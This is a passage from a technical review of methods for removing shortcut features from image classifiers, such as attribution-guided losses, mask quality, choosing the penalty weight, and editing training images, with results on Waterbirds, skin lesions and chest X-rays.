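They also give a theoretical reason why an incomplete mask hurts. If a classifier is allowed to use only some of the relevant features, its lowest possible error on images like the training images is at least as high as with all of them, and strictly higher if the missing features carry information that the rest do not. For example, a mask that covers a bird's beak but misses its feet raises this minimum error when the feet help to identify the species.

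Scattered errors are less serious than systematic ones. Yang blurred or inverted 15% of the maps before training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 stayed between 84.0% and 85.0%, and on the cuts of meat it fell by about two points, less than the variation between runs. The remaining correct maps could outweigh the faulty ones. If a segmentation program mistook the shoreline for part of the bird in every photograph, there would be no correct maps to offset the error. Ghitu and colleagues shifted or resized masks for R4 and also found that misplaced and oversized masks lowered accuracy.

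These results suggest checking a sample of automatic masks by eye before fine-tuning, which also shows whether the errors have a pattern. Koebler and colleagues asked 18 people with a background in data science to identify the irrelevant regions in some of the study's medical images, and the participants agreed with GPT-4o's choices 88% of the time.

### Shortcuts that nobody has noticed

A program can draw a mask of the object from the name of its class. The loss then penalises attribution outside the mask, including attribution to shortcuts that nobody has noticed. In the skin-lesion images, GPT-4o rejected regions that did not cover the lesion, even if they contained no patch. Koebler and colleagues suggest that this can also remove reliance on faint shadows and reflections, which neither the expert nor the model had described.

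But the experiments offer little evidence about such cases, because the researchers knew the shortcut in advance and usually named it in the prompt. Koebler and colleagues told GPT-4o that bandages, letters on X-rays and squares beside digits were irrelevant. On the knee X-rays, GPT-4o could not identify which parts of the joint mattered and rejected only the regions with the letter. For Decoy MNIST, Yang and colleagues listed "corner", "patch" and "box" among the background terms. These tests show that a program can find a known shortcut in thousands of images, which saves a lot of drawing, but not that it would have discovered the shortcut on its own.

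A language model can cause a shortcut to be kept by listing it as part of the class. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow useful context into the mask and give water as an example of evidence for a duck. On Waterbirds-100, water is the shortcut. Their filter keeps attributes that appear often in images of the class, so it would keep water, which appears behind every waterbird in the training set. Someone would have to read the list and decide which attributes belong to the animal.

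An automatically drawn mask also cannot remove shortcuts that overlap the object, such as a scanner's colour cast, even if it outlines the object perfectly. The direction penalty can address these shortcuts, but only after somebody has noticed them.

The confident images that Koebler and colleagues select could help people discover shortcuts. In their knee data, a person looking through these images would see the letter about twice as often as in a random sample. Describing each region in plain language might make the pattern easier to spot. A model can also be confident because of core features, so the person would still have to judge whether a recurring feature belongs to the class.

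## What the penalty costs in accuracy and why

Networks trained with a guidance loss often score lower than ordinary ones on test images that resemble the training images. For example, F1 usually fell on VOC as the maps improved, and RobustViT with hand-drawn masks lost an average of 0.8 points on ImageNet. The shortcut may have helped on those images, in which case even removing it perfectly would lower accuracy. The penalty may also have weakened core features, or the researcher may have chosen a poor guidance weight or stopped training at the wrong time.

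### The price of a correct repair

Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the core feature *x* is *y* plus standard normal noise. The shortcut *s* is also +1 or −1 and agrees with *y* in 95% of images. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of *y* = +1 as

2*x* + log(0.95/0.05) · *s* = 2*x* + 2.94*s*,

so the best classifier answers +1 whenever *x* + 1.47*s* is positive. When the shortcut agrees with the label, the classifier is right 99.3% of the time. When the shortcut disagrees, the core feature has to outweigh it, which happens only 31.8% of the time.

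| Classifier | In distribution | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut always misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, best weights | 96.0% | 65.6% | 31.8% |
| Both features, half the shortcut weight | 94.1% | 78.1% | 60.4% |
| Core feature alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Core feature alone, twice the noise variance | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

Removing the shortcut lowers in-distribution accuracy by 12 points, from 96% to about 84%. This drop is not a defect of the method, because no classifier that ignores *s* can score above 84.1% on these data.

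The last row represents a damaged network, which has lost part of its evidence about the core feature as well as the shortcut. Its in-distribution accuracy is 20 points below the original. Removing the shortcut accounts for 12 of those points and the damage for 8, but in-distribution accuracy alone can't separate the two. Accuracy on images where the shortcut is uninformative is more useful, because removing the shortcut raises it from 65.6% to 84.1% and the damage lowers it again.

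The penalty lowers accuracy only slightly when the core feature is nearly sufficient. If the noise had half the standard deviation, the core feature alone would score 97.7% and both features together 99.2%, a difference of 1.5 points. Digits are easy to recognise, so removing the grey square from Decoy MNIST reduces accuracy very little.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on shortcuts, describes the trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy as irreconcilable. In this example, the trade-off appears only when the average is taken over in-distribution images. If every group counts equally, the repair raises both worst-group and average accuracy. Delzer and Bender found that the two usually rose together in their tests.

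### Context that is useful

Whether removing a shortcut improves accuracy depends on how often the shortcut will agree with the label once the classifier is deployed. In the example, the classifier with both features beats the one with the core feature alone when the shortcut agrees in more than 77% of images. At 80% agreement, the classifier with both features scores 85.8% and the one with the core feature alone scores 84.1%, but a classifier with half the shortcut weight scores 88.8%. A guidance loss that aims for zero attribution on the background can therefore remove too much of the shortcut's influence.

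Water behind a duck is evidence of this kind. Most ducks in the wild are on or near water, so a network used there can benefit from the background when the bird is distant or partly hidden. If the network will instead classify ducks in farmyards or museum collections, the same feature is a shortcut. *The Clever Hans Mirage* discusses a similar example, cows and grass, and questions whether eliminating such correlations is always a good strategy.

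Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, measured what the background contributes by cropping it out. A detector drew boxes around likely objects, and a ConvNeXt network fine-tuned on such crops classified the objects. The researchers also tried choosing between the answer for the crop and the answer for the full image. They weighted the network's confidence in the crop's answer by the detector's score for the box, weighted its confidence for the full image similarly, and used the crop's answer only if its weighted confidence was higher.

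| Test set | Full image | Crop | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 82.4% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| FungiTastic, species of fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| CounterAnimal, animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 38.0% | 31.8% |
| Spawrious, dog breeds on switched backgrounds | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

Cropping lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet and almost three on fungi, whose species often grow in particular surroundings. Inaccurate boxes may account for part of the loss on fungi. The gains on unusual backgrounds were much larger, but cropping also enlarges the object, which may explain part of them. A fixed centre crop, which needs no detector, reached 76.7% accuracy on the rare CounterAnimal backgrounds.

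The combined rule recovered the losses on ImageNet and fungi and kept most of the gains elsewhere, though it lost 11 points on Spawrious. These results come from removing pixels, not from a guidance loss, but they suggest that where context is sometimes useful, a separate object classifier may work better than training one network to ignore the background everywhere.

### Penalties that also suppress core features

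A penalty damages core features when they can't be distinguished from the shortcut. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analysed this problem in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, using a linear model with three kinds of input. The known concepts *C* are the label's causes that an expert has named, the unknown concepts *U* are its causes that nobody has named, and *S* is the shortcut. A pretrained network extracts *U* and *S* together, so the researcher can't tell them apart and has to penalise the weights of both.

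The study concerns penalties on weights rather than attribution maps, but in a linear model the gradient of the output with respect to each input is that input's weight. Penalising the squared weights of *U* and *S* is therefore equivalent to a gradient penalty with a mask that covers the shortcut and part of the object.

Hong and colleagues state that an L1 penalty, the sum of absolute weights, can increase reliance on the shortcut. If *U* and *S* are perfectly correlated, the penalty is the same whichever of them carries the weight, so training may put all of it on the shortcut. They also state that an L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights, never increases the shortcut's weight, but it also shrinks the weight of *U*.

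The claim about L2 is too strong, because an L2 penalty can increase a feature's weight. Suppose the label equals *U*, which has variance 1, and *S* is *U* plus noise of variance 0.01. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for *U* and 0 for *S*. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, they become 0.50 and 0.45, because L2, like weight decay, pushes the weights towards an even split. The published proof shows that the weights shrink along certain mixtures of the features, but not that each feature's own weight shrinks. A penalty on *S* alone would keep the correct weights of 1 and 0.

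A second result concerns a shortcut *S* = *aC* + *bU*, with *a* and *b* positive. If all three weights are penalised, L1 removes the shortcut completely only if *a* + *b* ≤ 1. If the sum is larger, one unit of weight on the shortcut replaces more than one unit on the causes, so the model can fit the data with a smaller penalty by using the shortcut. Hong and colleagues recommend standardising the variables because, they say, *a* + *b* then equals 1. But when the causes are independent, standardising makes *a*² + *b*² equal 1 instead. For example, if *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, the sum *a* + *b* is 1.4, and the penalty is still smaller with the shortcut.

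Their condition for L2 cannot hold when *a*, *b* and the true weights are positive. It does hold if the penalty on the shortcut grows without limit relative to that on the other features, but setting the penalties this way again requires knowing which feature is the shortcut.

In one experiment, the researchers varied the correlation between *U* and *S* in the training data and made *S* random in the test data. The table gives the mean squared error on the test data. For the last column, they specified which feature was the shortcut, and the method penalised that feature 1,000 times as strongly as the others.

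| Correlation of *U* and *S* | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Shortcut identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 0.00 |

The L2 penalty worked when the shortcut was nearly unrelated to the unknown causes, but at correlations of 0.15 and above it was worse than no penalty. The L1 penalty failed only at the highest correlation. The targeted penalty worked at every correlation, so the failures came from penalising the wrong features rather than from using a penalty. Training error was practically zero in every case, so the failures could not be detected from it.

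The other experiments gave broadly similar results. When the shortcut depended only on the known concepts, which the L1 and L2 penalties do not penalize, all the penalties worked in a linear model. They no longer worked when Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a small neural network, whose later layers can amplify a weight that the penalty has shrunk. In a text task where negation words were the shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on those words also made predictions worse.

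For images, the mask should not cover the core features. This advice fits Ghitu and colleagues' finding that enlarged masks harmed R4 more than any other fault. Results with the 2017 loss on ISIC showed that even an exact mask does not fully protect accuracy in a deep network, because the same weights process the patch and the lesion.

### Choosing λ and the stopping point without unbiased images

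As Ross and colleagues warned, choosing λ by accuracy on ordinary validation images tends to let the network rely on the shortcut again. In the worked example, this search would choose λ = 0. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) adds that such validation sets can fail to distinguish between models.

The error can be very large. On Delzer and Bender's tissue images, where the shortcut was a hospital's colour cast, the uncorrected network scored 99.0% on validation images and 55.3% on a balanced test set. Exceptions in the training set cannot replace new ones, because a network can memorise them. On the images with bright and dark squares, the uncorrected network got every training image right, including the exceptions, but scored 1.8% on the worst test group.

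Stopping training at the wrong point can cancel the benefit of a correction. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) compared methods on the CelebA portraits when training stops at the highest average validation accuracy. Under this rule, many methods that infer groups from the data did worse than ordinary training. These methods don't use guidance losses, but a guidance loss has the same problem.

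Ross and colleagues set λ so that the weighted guidance loss is about as large as the classification loss, which gives a starting value. A researcher can then train with several values around it and compare the networks on altered validation images. The masks make it possible to paste a patch beside a malignant lesion, or exchange the backgrounds of two birds, and count how many predictions change. In-distribution accuracy still helps rule out values at which the network has stopped learning the task, but some drop is acceptable.

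The same count can determine when to stop training. Training should continue while the share of changed answers is falling and end when it levels off or when the classification loss on unaltered validation images starts to rise sharply. A low guidance loss is not enough reason to stop, since flat gradients can hide a shortcut that the network still uses. The test can't cover a shortcut that no mask can isolate, such as the camera view in a chest X-ray, and a network may react to traces of the editing.

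If the validation set contains some unlabelled exceptions, a program can try to find them. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses a trained network to divide each class's validation images into two sets, then selects the model with the highest accuracy on its worse set. This works because images that contradict the shortcut tend to have a high loss. The separation is only partial, with the share of exceptions differing by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two sets. The method doesn't help on data without exceptions, such as the Waterbirds-100 training set.

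*Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) instead detects attributes in the images, computes accuracy on the images with each attribute, and averages the results. Rare attributes then count as much as common ones. But if 95% of the birds on water are waterbirds, a network that relies only on the water still scores 95% on those images, so each class should also have equal weight within each attribute.

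### What a small unbiased set would buy

A few images that contradict the shortcut are enough to detect a large dependence on it. With 20 such images, the classifier with the shortcut in the worked example would get about 6 right, and the one without it about 17. The standard errors are 10 and 8 percentage points, so the 52-point gap would be easy to detect.

Detecting damage to core features takes many more images. Distinguishing an accuracy of 84.1% from one of 76.0% at two standard errors requires about 190 images for each network, or usually fewer if both networks classify the same images. A small unbiased set can therefore show that λ is far too low, but identifying the best value takes a much larger set.

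Very small validation sets can be misleading, particularly when a researcher compares many settings. Most of Delzer and Bender's symmetric tests have two rare groups with only two validation images in each, so a network that guesses gets all four images right one time in 16. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Some methods in their study did better with faulty automatic group labels than with the true ones, and they attribute this mainly to the unreliability of choosing settings on so few images.

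### Strengthening a second shortcut

Accuracy can also stay low after a correction successfully removes one shortcut, because the network uses another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reported this pattern in 2023, and *Inference Dynamics* provides newer measurements on the UrbanCars dataset, where both the background and an added object correlate with the type of car.

The study measured each cue's remaining influence, or residual, by comparing the corrected prediction with the prediction for an image without that cue. A residual of 1 means the two predictions are as far apart as before the correction, and 0 means they are identical.

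| Correction | Worst-group accuracy | Background residual | Object residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background only | 68.1% | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Object only | 65.8% | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| Background, then object | 80.1% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Correcting one cue raised the other's residual by 4% to 5% on average, and by more than 0.05 in 11.8% of single-cue corrections. The effect was small, and correcting a single cue still improved worst-group accuracy by about 20 points. Correcting both cues added at least 12 more points.

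These figures come from an intervention at inference, not a guidance loss, so the classifier's weights are unchanged. Even so, removing one shortcut can increase the influence of another. Suppose two shortcuts each add 3 to a logit and the core feature adds 2. Removing one shortcut lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.993, a change of less than 0.01. Removing the other as well lowers it to 0.88, a change of 0.11, because the probability is more sensitive to the logit when it is further from 1.

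The residual is also an imperfect measure of this effect because the reference image for the object cue still has its original background. Correcting the background can therefore change the object residual even if the network depends on the object as much as before. A more direct test would be to remove the object after correcting the background and measure how much the prediction changes.

Training with a guidance loss could make the effect larger or smaller. Once the penalty suppresses the first shortcut, the classification loss rises and gradient descent strengthens whatever else predicts the label, which may be the core feature or a second shortcut that the mask doesn't cover. Researchers who know of several shortcuts should therefore mask them all and measure accuracy for every combination. UrbanCars has eight combinations (two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object),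 so even 20 images per combination would require 160 images.

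## Comparison with retraining on images without the shortcut

A researcher who has masks can use them to choose which pixels of the training images to shuffle, replace or cut out, instead of putting the masks into the loss. Ordinary training on the edited images may be enough to remove the shortcut.

Editing the training images acts on the network's behaviour more directly than a gradient penalty does. In the earlier sigmoid example, the penalty is close to zero even though the network's answer depends almost entirely on the shortcut pixel. If an editing program sets that pixel to 0 or 1 at random in images of class 1, half of these images have a high cross-entropy, and gradient descent makes the network less dependent on the pixel.

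The pixels that replace the shortcut must carry no information about the label. On Decoy MNIST, giving each grey square a random shade achieves this. Shuffling the square's 16 pixels changes nothing, because they all have the same shade. Shuffling them together with the black background scatters them over the image, but their shade still identifies the digit. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other edits in use, such as synthesising new images and swapping shortcut features between existing ones.

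In their clothing experiments, Dembinsky and colleagues used the same object masks for the guidance losses and for editing the training images. Training on views that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the class, compared with at most 1.6 points for the guidance losses. The gains were clearest for coloured squares and for backgrounds that closely matched the class in training. They were weaker for the colour cast, which also covers the clothing and so survives the edit. Removing the clothing and training the network to be less confident about what was left rarely helped. The caveat about choosing λ on the test images applies to these figures too.

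Editing images has no advantage over the penalty when the penalty already works well. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared the 2017 loss with counterexamples, which are edited training images that weaken the link between shortcut and label. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Clothing with grey squares | Skin lesions |
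|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| 2017 loss | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary, on images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

Both methods recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on the first two datasets, but their attribution maps differed more. On the clothing dataset, the score for input gradients in the irrelevant region fell from 25.0% to 0.0% with the 2017 loss and to 8.1% with counterexamples. The 2017 loss penalizes those gradients directly, so the larger drop doesn't show that it corrected the network better. On skin lesions, neither method improved overall test accuracy, although accuracy on one group of images could have changed.

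### Chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues included training on masked images as a control in their study of attribution penalties. They used a ResNet-18 throughout, searched for a learning rate and a λ with one random seed, and then averaged ten runs. In the control, the network was trained only on images whose pixels outside the object mask were shuffled afresh each time, then tested on whole images. Shuffling destroys shapes without changing the distribution of brightness or adding a constant artefact such as a black border.

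They also proposed a method called activation difference (ActDiff), which classifies the whole image and uses the edited one as a reference:

−log *p*(*x*) + λ · ‖*h*(*x̃*) − *h*(*x*)‖₂,

where *x̃* is the edited image and *h* gives the activations of a late layer. The added term is small only if shuffling the surroundings barely changes these activations. In an adversarial version, a second network learns to distinguish the activations of edited and whole images, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable.

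Masked training and ActDiff both solved the artificial task with one or two crosses, on which ordinary training had an AUC of 0. The adversarial version also solved it but had more difficulty converging. Masking removed the misleading box from the training images, yet the masked network's average attribution map still highlighted the box in test images. Filters that learn to detect the edges of a cross probably also respond to the edges of a box, even if the network's final answer does not depend on that response.

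The X-ray results were less clear. The table gives test AUC.

| Training | Heart, skewed | Heart, balanced | Pneumonia, skewed | Pneumonia, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2017 loss | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

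The skewed columns use the reversed test sets described earlier. In the balanced columns, disease is unrelated to the hospital or camera view in both training and testing, so these results are not directly comparable with the skewed ones. A network trained on balanced data gains little from using the hospital, so it would probably also do well on the reversed images, but the study did not measure this.

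On the skewed heart task, training on masked images and training with GradMask both beat ordinary training. Training on masked images did slightly better than GradMask, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference is only about one standard error.

The 2017 loss did worst, but the experiment hardly tested it, because the search selected the lowest λ allowed, 0.0001, on both skewed tasks. On the heart task, the search also selected a learning rate less than a tenth of the one for ordinary training. That low learning rate may explain the lower AUC better than the penalty does. When Viviano and colleagues later fixed λ at 1 and kept the same learning rate, the AUC was 0.59, almost the same as before.

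On the skewed pneumonia task, training on masked images raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.56, and GradMask raised it to 0.49. Guessing would score 0.5, so the network may only have stopped using the shortcut, without learning to recognise pneumonia. On balanced data, training on masked images reduced the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, the same as guessing.

One possible explanation is that the editing itself revealed the label. Only patients with pneumonia have boxes around the diseased area. If the program treats images with and without boxes differently, the network can learn to classify by the pattern of shuffling, which is absent from unshuffled images. Masks for this kind of training should come from both classes and have similar sizes and positions.

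### The effect of the validation images

The added loss term may not be the reason for ActDiff's result of 0.68, which appears to be the best correction on the pneumonia task. In an appendix to the same study, Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller values of λ. The search selected about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71. At that value the added term is practically absent, so it can hardly explain the improvement from 0.20 to 0.71.

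The validation images are a more likely cause. They had the same reversed correlation as the test images, and the researchers used them to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. A network that briefly associated pneumonia with the opposite camera view would have scored well on both sets. In another experiment, the validation images had the same skew as the training images, λ was 1, and the other settings were unchanged. The table gives averages over five runs.

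| Training | Heart, validation | Heart, test | Pneumonia, validation | Pneumonia, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Masked images | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

ActDiff's AUC on the pneumonia test fell from 0.68 to 0.33, below that of ordinary training. Training on masked images did best on both tests, and Viviano and colleagues point out that it has no λ to choose. It is a useful correction on the heart task even without unbiased validation images, but on the pneumonia task every method did worse than guessing.

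They conclude that the validation images should come from a different environment than the training images, and that nobody needs to know exactly how the two differ. Balanced validation images would be safer than reversed ones, on which a network could score well by adopting the opposite shortcut.

### Maps and accuracy in the X-ray tests

Networks that generalised better did not consistently have better maps, contrary to what Viviano and colleagues had expected. On the skewed heart task, GradMask raised the overlap (IoU) between input gradients and mask from 0.40 to 0.57, while masked training had an overlap of 0.38 but a higher AUC. On balanced heart images, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 with almost no change in AUC. On the skewed pneumonia task, GradMask had the best overlap but an AUC no better than guessing, and ActDiff had slightly worse overlap than ordinary training.

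They suggest that a network can build filters from the permitted region that also respond to similar shapes elsewhere, as with the crosses and the box. Such a filter produces attribution outside the mask even if the network learned it from the right anatomy. The mask can also contain part of the shortcut, and none of the methods is guaranteed to remove that part.

The paper's caveats limit how far the finding extends. The datasets were small, the shifts were large and the images were medical. Methods that control attribution without masks might also show a closer relation between overlap and AUC. The pneumonia task is weaker evidence because some of its differences in AUC may come from the choice of stopping point. The heart task gives cleaner evidence because the contrast between masked training and GradMask does not depend on reversed validation images.

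### Leaving out the patched skin photographs

The simplest edit to the training set is to delete every image that contains the shortcut. Rieger and colleagues compared their CDEP penalty with this option on the ISIC photographs. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 and gave the two classes equal weight in the loss. The results in the table are averages over three runs.

| Training | AUC, no patches in test | F1, no patches in test | AUC, all test images | F1, all test images |
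|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 2017 loss | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best in every column, but it beat training without the patched images by only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. The network trained without those images also had less data, since removing them discarded about half of the benign photographs, or more than 40% of the dataset, and it still improved on ordinary training. A fairer comparison would keep these photographs and cover each patch with skin from the same image.

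The test also cannot measure how well either method removed the shortcut, because none of its images shows a malignant lesion with a patch. In the *S²COPE* test, which added such patches, filtering the training images helped only a little. CDEP might do better or worse on such a test.

The low scores of the 2017 loss are weak evidence against it, because the small batches kept Rieger and colleagues from searching widely for better settings.

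Neither correction addressed a second shortcut, the rulers and similar measures visible in some photographs. In a rough count, these appeared in 13% of malignant photographs and 5% of benign ones, and networks trained with and without CDEP both used them. Deleting the photographs with rulers would remove a larger share of the malignant lesions, which are already scarce, so covering the rulers would be better.

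### Generated images

In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021), Chang, Adam and Goldenberg added edited images to the training set and kept the originals. The network therefore still trained on whole images, which avoids the mismatch between training and test images that occurred in the X-ray control.

One kind of edit keeps the object and its label but replaces the background with noise, shuffled pixels or another scene. The other removes the object and fills the gap. When the object is removed, the loss is −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the network's predicted probability of the original label. This trains the network not to classify a lake without a bird as a waterbird.

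The comparison loss penalises the squared gradient of the correct class's logit outside the object. It replaces the original 2017 loss, which did not perform well in these experiments. The table gives averages of three runs. In Waterbirds, 95% of training birds appear on their usual background, and "flipped" means that all test birds appear on the opposite background. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine classes, and its test images here have the background of a different class. The last column gives the AUC for animals photographed by automatic cameras at new locations.

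| Training | Waterbirds, usual | Waterbirds, flipped | ImageNet-9 | New camera locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 76.1% | 47.5% | 0.702 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.4% | 77.6% | 48.5% | 0.722 |
| Background shuffled | 98.4% | 79.6% | 53.3% | 0.708 |
| Object removed, gap inpainted | 95.2% | 85.6% | 50.0% | 0.701 |
| Both edits and the penalty | 94.8% | 90.6% | 55.5% | 0.732 |

The fills in the last row differ slightly between datasets. Editing clearly beat the penalty on Waterbirds and beat it by a smaller margin on ImageNet-9. On the camera images, the penalty did better than any single edit, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Chang and colleagues had not trained their inpainting network on camera-trap photographs and suggest that this might have produced better fills.

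Removing the bird helps partly because Waterbirds has only two classes. "Not a waterbird" therefore means "landbird", so the edited images teach the network to associate an empty lake with landbirds. This counteracts the shortcut, and enough of this training would reverse it. The network still did better on usual backgrounds than on flipped ones, so training had not reversed the shortcut.

Shuffling the background also improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs, from 82.0% to 83.5%. The background helps the network classify these photographs, so ignoring it cannot explain the gain. Chang and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra images of each object, which help the network recognise objects in general. To measure dependence on the background separately, they tested how much the probability of a class rose when its typical background appeared behind another object. The rise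 was 10.1 percentage points with ordinary training, 9.9 with the penalty, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with inpainting. Inpainting therefore reduced dependence on the background most, although shuffling gave higher accuracy.

They also found that attribution maps predicted accuracy poorly. On flipped Waterbirds, a very strong penalty raised the score for how well the map picks out the bird, from 48.8 to 57.7, but accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.4%. Inpainting left the score nearly unchanged at 48.4 and raised accuracy to 85.6%.

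The size of these improvements depends on how many images have boxes. When Chang and colleagues added ImageNet photographs without boxes, which they could not edit, the advantage over ordinary training shrank.

### Edits chosen by an attribution map

An attribution map can replace the hand-drawn mask if the goal is to hide whatever the network currently relies on. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) train a network normally, then compute a version of Grad-CAM for every training image. They black out pixels that score more than two standard deviations above the image's mean and fine-tune the network on the masked images for one pass at a low learning rate. Longer fine-tuning or a higher learning rate made the network forget useful features.

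The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in portraits, and only 0.85% of training images show blond men. MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% with ordinary training to 78.0%, but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 91.3%. It needed no group labels, even to choose its settings. In a test with blue squares beside digits, masking random areas worked much less well than masking the areas MaskTune selected.

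For Waterbirds, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues made a second kind of data correction. They noticed that some background photographs already contained birds and that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird", so they removed or relabelled these images. Ordinary training on the corrected data reached 80.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with a published 60% on the original data. MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy to 86.4%, while average accuracy fell by one point. The two figures for ordinary training come from different experiments, but the gap between them suggests that correcting the data may have helped more than MaskTune did.

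Like the find-another-explanation procedure of Ross and colleagues, MaskTune can push a network towards the shortcut if the network already relies on a core feature. Its threshold also selects only a small part of the image for masking, so most of a lake would remain visible. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that masking may fail when the shortcut is a faint change in all pixel values, such as one that a camera adds.

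Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, weaken the evidence instead of deleting it. Subset-selected counterfactual augmentation (SS-CA) divides an image into regions and picks a rival class, such as "coot" for a picture of a goose. It then builds a set of regions, adding at each step the one that best satisfies two conditions: removing the set should favour the rival, and the set alone should still support the correct class.

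The method fills the selected regions with a mixture of blurred content, coarse detail and average colour. It keeps the edited image only if the margin of the correct class has fallen but the network still classifies the image correctly. It then adds the image to the training set with its original label. Training with it took 1.54 times as long as ordinary training and used 1.37 times as much memory.

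The gains varied widely between networks. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, the set of art and sculptures, rose from 31.6% to 49.7% for a classifier on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, from 37.1% to 40.8% for a vision transformer, and from 36.8% to 38.4% for a ResNet-101. The ResNet-101 did not improve on ordinary ImageNet images.

For CLIP, most of the benefit on ImageNet-R came from the fill. With the selected regions but without the mixed fill, accuracy was 34.8%. Chen and colleagues did not report a version that applied the same fill to random regions, so it is unclear how much choosing regions by attribution adds to a good blur. Their tests also contain no known shortcut. Blurring the regions that support the correct answer encourages a network to use other evidence as well, but on Waterbirds-100 that other evidence could be the water. The RRDA results described earlier have the same gap.

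### What each route needs

Guidance losses and image edits can use the same masks, and both work when only some of the images have masks. An edit also needs something to replace the pixels it removes. For a grey square this is a random shade, and for a patch on the skin it may be clean skin from the same photograph. Rieger and colleagues argue that building an edited dataset is often infeasible because it takes too much computation or the images are too hard to make. These problems are less serious for small artefacts than for whole backgrounds.

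A bad replacement for the removed part of an image can become a new shortcut. When Chang and colleagues removed the birds and filled the gap with shuffled pixels, accuracy on flipped Waterbirds fell from 76.1% to 71.7%, whereas realistic inpainting raised it to 85.6%. The network can learn that a noisy rectangle means "no bird" without changing how it treats real lakes. Chang and colleagues removed rectangles because the outline of the gap can also identify the object, as a duck-shaped hole would. Chen and colleagues warn that black masks, noise and foreign backgrounds can also distort an image.

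The penalty leaves the image intact, but it requires a choice of λ and access to the network's gradients. Friedrich and colleagues note that counterexamples work with any type of model, including non-differentiable ones. A decision-tree classifier, for example, can be trained on edited images but not with a gradient penalty. Editing has its own settings, such as the type of fill. A training step with both of Chang's edits processes three versions of each image, so it takes about three times as long as an ordinary step, which is comparable to a step with a gradient penalty.

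For some shortcuts, editing the images works much better than penalising attributions. Converting the coloured digits to greyscale removes the shortcut completely, whereas the penalties removed it only partly. For other colour shortcuts, Chang and colleagues similarly propose generating copies of each object in random colours. Such edits require knowing what the shortcut is, not just where the object lies.

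In other cases, a penalty is the safer choice. If a ruler lies across a lesion, an inpainting program has to fill in the tissue beneath it, and the result may look healthier or more diseased than the real lesion. A penalty on the ruler's pixels avoids this problem because it leaves the image unchanged. If nobody can reproduce or undo a scanner effect, an expert may still be able to label which images have it, and those labels are enough for a penalty on a direction in a hidden layer.

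Neither a pixel penalty nor a simple edit can isolate the camera view in a chest X-ray. Where both methods work, researchers can combine them. On Waterbirds, adding the penalty to both edits raised accuracy on flipped backgrounds from 89.6% to 90.6%. On the camera images, the penalty plus one edit reached an AUC of 0.740, compared with 0.722 for the penalty alone.

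## Comparison with retraining on balanced data and with weight editing

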